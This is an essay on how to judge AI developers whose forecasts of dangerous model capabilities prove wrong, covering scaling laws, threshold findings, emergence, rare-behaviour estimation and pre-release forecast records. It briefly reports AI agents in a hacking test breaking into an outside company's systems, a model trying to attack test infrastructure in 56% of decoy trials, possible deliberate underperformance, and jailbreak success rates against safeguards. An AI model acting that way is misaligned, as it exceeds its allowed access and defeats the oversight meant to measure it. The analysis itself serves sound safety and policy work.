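# Fair Accountability for AI Developers Whose Capability Forecasts Turn Out Wrong

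## What AI developers predict and how the predictions go wrong

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call these companies frontier developers. Before they release a new model, and sometimes before they train it, they predict what it can or will be able to do. These predictions are called capability forecasts, and they are made before anyone knows for certain. Many concern harmless skills such as programming. The most important ones concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers without human guidance.

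The companies act on these forecasts through safety frameworks. Each of the three has published one, which names capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and commits the company to stronger protections once a model reaches one. If a developer wrongly judges that a model falls short of a threshold, it releases the model with protections that are too weak. Overestimating the model's abilities leads to protections that get in the way of people doing useful work.

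Developers have to forecast a model's abilities because nobody writes them in by hand. They develop gradually during training, and the developer learns what they are afterwards. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper on the assumptions behind safety tests, observes that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". Some forecasts will therefore be wrong however hard the company tries, and regulators, courts and citizens need a way to distinguish these from forecasts that are wrong through lack of effort.

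### Four kinds of statement

Developers make some predictions before training a model. They train a series of small models, measure how the models' error at predicting text (the "loss") falls as size, data and computing power grow, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The formula gives the expected loss of a much larger model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. This claim covers only overall strength and leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a remark that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure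 of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

A developer makes a threshold finding later, when the model exists and the developer must decide whether it has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, concludes that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company "cannot rule out" this. A threshold finding is still a forecast, even though the model can already be tested, because the developer is predicting what the model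 will do for strangers who have worse intentions and more time than the testers had.

Developers also claim that their safeguards are sufficient. In the September announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the model. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on other safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen traffic, catching most of those attempts.

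Finally, developers forecast when a capability will arrive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki tells readers to expect "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, and suggests that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. It is hard to see what would prove the 2027 statement wrong. Anthropic made a forecast that was easier to check in early 2025, when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and acknowledged a real possibility that models in the near future would need stronger protections. By May, it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed them.

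### How a developer reaches a threshold finding

Of the four, the threshold finding matters most, because the safety frameworks base their obligations on it. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure, in which developers work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. The CB-2 finding is an example of this procedure.

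Anthropic began with a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system. For CB-2 it imagined a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists it would normally have to recruit. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could take that specialist's place. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used proxy tasks. In one, five teams, each built around a biologist with a doctorate, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease with the model's help. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

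The next step was elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. An ordinary release refuses dangerous requests, so it would look weaker in testing than it is. The human testers therefore mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, and gave it web search and research tools.

Experts then scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, which is a wide disagreement for a measure meant to inform a decision about weapons. No expert has yet given any model a 4. After weighing this evidence, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that take expertise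 to catch. It still restricted access to the riskier biology.

No formula connects the scores to the conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November review of the next version, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have led Anthropic to say that it had. The complaint seems right, because an outsider cannot check afterwards whether the developer followed its own rule if the developer never states that number.

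For models that do not exist yet, the developer also looks for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and pauses to strengthen its protections when a model shows them. This works only if the precursors appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for someone to notice them.

### Where the errors come from

The most basic failure is to miss a capability because nobody thought to look for it. Barnett and Thiergart think experts might eventually be able to list all the ways criminals could misuse a model, but cannot yet. They are more pessimistic about listing the ways a model could cause harm on its own, since it may notice some that humans do not. Developers can miss emergent capabilities for the same reason, as these appear in larger models without anyone having extrapolated them from smaller ones.

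Testers may also test for the right ability but fail to bring it out. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic believes the effect was too small to matter. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions well enough to get useful answers, so a low score can reflect the tester's skill as much as the model's ability. Models may also underperform on purpose.

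A test result may be weak evidence of what a model can do in the real world. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic now doubts that a pass means much, because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The company plans to retire the test. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of software exploits. OpenAI worried that answers leaked into the training data had inflated the score, so it built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on the new test.

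A developer can correctly predict what a model is able to do and still be badly wrong about its propensity, or what it tends to do. After the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into an outside company's systems, OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the infrastructure around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. Also in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity testing.

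Safeguards also fail, sometimes for mundane reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's new measures, which centred on classifiers that block dangerous biology, as "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's own disclosures, those classifiers were off from that month until April 2026 for all traffic from the outside firms that supply human feedback. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

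Overestimating danger is also an error, and it has drawbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions. The September releases, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model under different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of the safeguards' effect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that the more restricted version scored 5.1 points lower on a programming benchmark whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate security work. These precautions may well be justified, but a rule that punished only underestimates would push developers to call everything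 dangerous.

Most of these errors start with an assumption that nobody wrote down. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and would have regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so the rule would immediately stop much frontier work. A developer could fairly reply that strong safeguards are a better response to doubt than a halt. Publishing the assumptions would still be useful without the halt, because an investigator could find the one that failed and ask what the developer had done to check it.

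### Doubt that effort could have removed

The answer to that last question depends on whether the uncertainty was reducible. Uncertainty is reducible if reasonable work, such as running the version of the model without refusals or checking that a classifier is switched on, would have removed it. It is irreducible if no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could have removed it at the time. Barnett and Thiergart give a possible example of irreducible uncertainty when they write that no method exists for predicting whether there will be a gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability, or how large it will be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar worry among its limitations, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

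Whether a forecaster could have foreseen a break in a trend depends on what data they had. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures and found loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, loss would take more than two and a half years to fall from 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70. At the new rate, it takes under five months. An outsider who extrapolated the old line in 2025 had no data that would have warned of the break, though researchers inside OpenAI may have had some from their own experiments.

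A charge of carelessness also depends on timing. OpenAI's decoy test came after the Hugging Face incident, so judging such a charge would require asking whether a careful developer would have built one beforehand.

### Process and outcome

Because some doubt is irreducible, good work can end badly and bad work can end well.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | The developer tests thoroughly, finds the model below the threshold, and is right. | The developer tests thoroughly, but the model has a dangerous ability that no reasonable test would have shown. |
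| **Bad process** | The developer leaves a safeguard off without noticing, and nobody exploits the gap. | The developer skips an obvious test, and someone uses the ability that the test would have revealed. |

Blame should depend only on the developer's process. Suppose two developers run identical tests, get identical results and make the same decision, but one of the models turns out to have a dangerous ability that the tests missed. Blaming only that model's developer would punish it for something neither company could have discovered, and would teach the rest of the industry nothing it could act on. It would also be wrong to excuse a bad process because nothing happened. Based on the published account, Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers belong in the bottom left of the table, as a case of bad process, even though there was no known misuse.

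A bad outcome is still a reason to examine the developer's files, and it may be some evidence of what they contain. It may also determine who ought to pay for the damage, which is a different question from who deserves blame.

The table also covers bad outcomes that result from caution. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared the effects of generating text on demand. The model was harmless, but the review *Claude Mythos* describes the concern as "highly reasonable" at the time, which would put the decision in the top right of the table.

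### Wrong, careless or dishonest

People who are angry about a failed forecast tend not to distinguish between accusing the developer of being wrong, careless or dishonest. A developer was wrong if what it stated doesn't match what happened. It was careless if it fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done with the knowledge then available, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence. It was dishonest if it stated something it didn't believe, and proving that takes evidence of belief, such as internal messages or test results that the company left out.

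None of the three implies another. A company that privately expects its model to cross a threshold but announces that the model will not has lied, even if the model then falls short. A company that only ever announces that it "cannot rule out" a capability will rarely be wrong, but it may be very careless about what it does next.

The dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows how easily an accusation of error can become one of dishonesty. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. He cited an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. In September Anthropic had based its finding for Mythos 5.1 partly on seeing no sustained doubling of pace, so METR's figure is a serious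 reason to think that the November finding might be wrong. By itself, however, an outside estimate does not show that Anthropic was dishonest, because it does not show what the company's staff believed. Anthropic's earlier openness about its doubts is some evidence that it was not. In a passage of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which a reader copied into a discussion thread started by andsoitis, the company wrote of its finding on the same subject: "We hold this with less confidence than for any prior model."

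## How well AI capabilities can be predicted

A forecast is careless only if a careful developer would have made a better one, so anyone judging a failed forecast needs to know how good the best forecasts are. That depends heavily on what the developer is predicting. Before a company trains a large model, it can very accurately predict the model's average error at guessing text. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, and the ones that matter for safety are among the hardest.

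### What a scaling law predicts

At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". When the model is given the first three words, its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The model's overall loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average of this value over every token in a large body of text. A perfect model would have a loss of zero, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

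A common form of scaling law is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where L is the loss and C is the computing power that goes into training. The developer estimates a, b and c from small models. The constant c is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the rest. Curves like this hold over enormous ranges, which is why forecasts of loss are so reliable.

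Loss is a poor guide to specific capabilities because it is an average over everything in the text, including closing brackets and stock phrases. A model could get much better at the few tokens that decide whether a chemical procedure works, and the average would barely change. OpenAI's figures illustrate this. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.90 on OpenAI's own code, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a news report on Kaplan's article. That means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%. At a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, that probability is about 47%. Nobody could have predicted the mathematics from knowing in advance that the probability would rise by six percentage points.

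### The emergence debate

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly while particular skills can appear abruptly. One of their examples was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect that a larger one could add three-digit numbers reliably.

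Later that year, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They plotted test scores for several families of models against the amount of computation used to train them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing. Models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

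Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10.

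| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error rate per token and triples the score. At 0.50, the model would pass about one question in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a hundred-question test and appear to lack the ability.

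Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in the GPT-3 family's abilities came from how those abilities were measured. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. When they used larger tests, small models that had appeared to score zero were occasionally right. In BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade with no partial credit. They also created apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict scoring rule.

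Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact match can hide gradual progress, and found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because the jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the literature, concludes that a well-chosen metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

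OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly. These forecasts were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

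OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. The method only works if small models succeed at least occasionally, since a success rate of zero has no logarithm and gives the forecaster nothing to extrapolate. Dangerous abilities at the frontier tend to resemble those 15 problems, so the method probably can't predict many of them.

The GPT-4 Technical Report also includes an ability that broke its trend. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must say whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when a good bet has lost or a bad bet has won. Judging forecasters fairly takes roughly the same skill. Larger models had been doing worse at this task than smaller ones, so forecasters extrapolating the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got essentially every answer right.

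### Dangers that are all-or-nothing

Many real dangers are all-or-nothing, so Schaeffer's argument doesn't show that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually. If one step in making a toxin fails, there may be no toxin, and an exploit that almost works doesn't let the attacker in. Exact match is the right metric for harms like these, because whether anyone is harmed depends on whether the whole attempt succeeds.

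On long tasks, a small gain in per-step reliability can produce a large jump in the success rate. Suppose an attack takes a hundred steps and every one has to work. At 95% reliability per step, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. The programmer Willison (2026) described this effect as a user, writing that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became solvable.

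A model can therefore become dangerous suddenly even when its underlying abilities improve smoothly. If the developer could have measured that smooth progress, the suddenness of the harm is a poor excuse. Two hacking benchmarks differ in how well they can show such progress. ExploitBench covers 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gives credit for each of 16 abilities an attacker might gain on the way to full control. ExploitGym covers 898 vulnerabilities and gives a point only if the model gets its own code to run. A developer who used only ExploitGym might see scores stay near zero and then jump, while ExploitBench could show the model's gradual progress before the jump.

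The developer can reasonably reply that it is much easier to identify the intermediate steps that mattered afterwards than beforehand. The formula also assumes that every step is about equally difficult and that errors are independent. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a model that does 99 steps very well but cannot do the remaining one will fail every time until it learns that step. Partial credit would give almost no warning of when that will happen. So the fair complaint against a developer is usually that it never looked for partial progress, and only sometimes that it misread what it found.

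### Behaviours too rare for testing to find

Low success rates also cause trouble because a test may never detect them. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a behaviour's probability is well below 1/n, n random trials will almost always contain no examples of it, and the tester can't distinguish one chance in ten billion from a probability ten billion times smaller.

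If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no cases. After release, a million conversations would produce about ten. A developer who finds no failures in 1,000 tests can rule out only failure rates above about three in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company may therefore truthfully report no failures in testing and still have shown very little about what will happen at scale.

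Wu and Hilton look for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for an example, though in a narrow setting where the behaviour is a single output token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, covers broader behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry. The researchers start with a modest set of queries and estimate each one's "elicitation probability", the chance that it will produce the behaviour. Nearly all of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and the largest grows in a regular way as the set of queries gets bigger. By extending that pattern, the researchers could forecast the largest probability in a set up to a thousand times the size of the one they tested.

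Forecasting how a model will respond to future queries from its responses to tested ones is a real advance, and a developer that released a model to millions of people without attempting anything similar would now need to explain why. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the tested ones. That may be true of ordinary users' queries, but attackers look for queries that nobody tested.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers estimates for individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues. Finding realistic examples of the behaviour to study and fix remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares methods for producing transcripts in which a model does some specified rare thing. It uses behaviours simple enough for a text-matching rule to detect, such as profanity or switching language. No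 method was both efficient and faithful to what the model would do, and no training method from earlier work beat the obvious baseline of sampling until examples turn up and then training a copy of the model on them. Since the best tools struggle even with these simple behaviours, it seems harsh to call a developer negligent for not having found every rare way its model could help someone obtain a weapon.

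### Extrapolating test scores

For abilities that do show up in tests, forecasts usually extend a line drawn through past scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this is justified, using existing data on "downstream" scaling laws, which predict a large model's score on a task from the loss of smaller models. After a suitable transformation, the data fitted a straight line closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Other studies cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* found tasks where scores fall as models get larger, and some where they fall and then recover.

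The same review also describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss does track ability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stays the same. But frontier developers change their data with nearly every new model because better data is one of the main ways to improve performance.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways of predicting the test scores of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. One predicts the score directly from computing power or release date. The other first predicts a general measure of ability, such as a chess-style rating based on people's preferences between chatbots, and then fits an S-shaped curve from that measure to the test score. The paper's forecast for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 54% for agents with little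 elicitation effort and 87% for the best ones. The best published scores were around 81%, so the forecast for the best agents was a little high but respectable. The gap between 54% and 87% shows how ambiguous a forecast of "the model's ability" is unless the forecaster states how hard testers will try to get the best performance from the model.

Trends can also change pace. METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that they can complete with a given success rate. It originally estimated that this doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of roughly ten times a year. A forecaster who trusted the original figure would have underestimated the time horizon by a factor of about three after one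 year and ten after two. The original forecast was careful, even though its headline figure was wrong. METR's first report did mention that progress might have sped up in 2024, but METR had only six data points to go on.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found faster progress on three of four metrics, while the fourth followed a single straight line throughout. The fourth metric came from a test that allows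 five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for those conditions.

Extrapolation can overshoot as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the estimates and the internal figures measure rather different things. Still, someone who used the benchmark trend to predict what models would do at work would have greatly overestimated them and been too alarmed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure,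 which makes prediction harder still.

### Loss and ability come apart

Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures offer an unusual chance to check how much a developer could have learned from loss, its most predictable number.

Loss did little to predict AI capabilities between 2023 and late 2025. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, from 0.902 to 0.904, but Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

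Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. This is a problem for safety because a developer who declares that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold is asserting an upper bound. Loss alone can't support that claim, no matter how accurately the developer predicted the loss.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Cotra and Denain measured loss falling at four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers present as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason step by step, and progress at that can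 raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models may have differed over time in how much of their improvement came from each kind of progress. This hypothesis fits the flat years well, though it would be more convincing if it had been proposed before the data came in.

The break might be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

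If the break is real, it may have been foreseeable. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains it. By this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in much those terms. The explanation is plausible, but gw doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, people inside OpenAI had good reason to expect the jump, so it could be careless for the company to make a forecasting error that would be excusable from an outsider.

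### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

The clearest measurement of a model exceeding expectations is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have predicted its level of skill in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

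The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took a while to become clear. Some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum, so the results could not reveal the difference. Sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating were often looking at those results, and their doubts were not unreasonable.

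Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill, and the evidence about it is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Greater ability may not explain all of the rise, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in discovery lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

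The British government's AI Security Institute saw the jump mainly in long tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model continued the existing trend of improvement on "capture-the-flag" puzzles, which are self-contained hacking exercises, and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A fairly ordinary gain in reliability at each step would be expected to have this effect, because the chances of success at each step multiply over a long attack, but the scores alone can't prove that this was the cause.

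Knowing the model's size also removes part of the surprise. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend once one allows for its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself something of a break. Anthropic knew the model's size during training and outsiders did not, so the seven months measure how surprised an outsider extrapolating the trend should have been. Anthropic should have been less surprised, because it also had its scaling laws and early versions of the model.

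### Kind, date and size

All this suggests asking separately whether a developer should have foreseen the kind of ability, when it would appear, and how strong it would be. A developer may deserve blame for missing one of these but not the others.

The kind of ability a model will have is usually the easiest thing to predict. By the time Mythos Preview appeared, researchers had been testing models on exploits for years, and scores were rising. A developer who said in 2026 that it had never imagined a model that could write working exploits would have no excuse. It would have a better excuse for missing something like hindsight neglect, where the trend suggested the wrong prediction. A developer may not be at fault at all for failing to name a misuse that nobody had described and no precursor had suggested.

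Predicted dates are much less reliable. The main trend in agents' abilities turned out to be twice as fast as METR first estimated, and one model then arrived seven months ahead of another trend. An error of half a year is therefore ordinary and weak evidence of carelessness. The same record makes it hard to defend a developer that assumed nothing could happen before the date of its central estimate.

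The size of a capability jump is the hardest part to forecast, and it is often hard to establish even afterwards. Two months after the release of Mythos Preview, when dozens of organisations had access to the model, Epoch could quantify the jump for exploits but not for finding bugs. Anyone who claims that the developer should have predicted the size of the jump has to specify the test, the amount of elicitation and the budget. They also need to know what results the company had by then from its smaller models and from partly trained versions of the model, because those results may have made the jump much less surprising inside the company than outside it.

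## Putting a forecast on record before release

Anyone judging a failed forecast has to know what the developer predicted, in what words and on what evidence. If the developer never wrote this down, critics and the developer must reconstruct it afterwards, and both will tend to get it wrong. Critics are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. The developer will be tempted to reinterpret its old statements to fit the outcome.

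In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had released with the model. Because the clarification was not published before the release, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had meant this all along.

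A large developer makes dozens of predictions a year in system cards, interviews and blog posts. After a failure, critics will quote the most confident one and the company will quote the most cautious. A complete, dated list prevents this selective quotation. The list has to include the forecasts that came true, because otherwise readers can't tell a bad forecaster from a good one who had a single bad miss.

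Careful developers should want their forecasts on record before release. If a company tests thoroughly and still misses something, the record is its best evidence that it was unlucky.

### What a checkable forecast contains

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck recommends writing forecasts as precisely as contracts on the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, where someone must later decide who won. He lists five things that every forecast of a catastrophe should specify, using a hypothetical release of GPT-7 as an example. The forecaster states the condition (OpenAI offers general access before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards), the outcome (a biological incident that kills at least a million people), the deadline (June 2029), the place (anywhere in the world) and the model's causal role (access to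 it was a substantial contributing factor, or the incident would not have happened without it).

The condition matters because forecasts change behaviour. If OpenAI added the safeguards in response to the forecast and no disaster followed, the forecast would be void instead of wrong. The model's causal role will be harder to settle, since people could argue for years about whether it was a "substantial" factor in an attack.

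A capability forecast also needs to name the test and the amount of elicitation, give a probability or range, and state its assumptions and the results that would count against it.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Astra reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattack. That statement is compatible with a probability of 2% or 98%. The table shows how OpenAI could have used the form to be more specific. The figures are invented, because only OpenAI had the results needed for real ones. The test is ExploitGym, the collection of 898 real vulnerabilities described earlier.

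| Part of the forecast | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Model | The version of Astra that OpenAI intends to release, run without its production safeguards |
| Ability | Turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks with no human guidance |
| Test | All of ExploitGym, with five attempts per vulnerability and a fixed computing budget for each attempt |
| Forecast | A 60% chance that the model succeeds on at least half of the vulnerabilities, and an 80% chance that it succeeds on between 350 and 620 |
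| Date | Testing finishes by 1 September 2026 |
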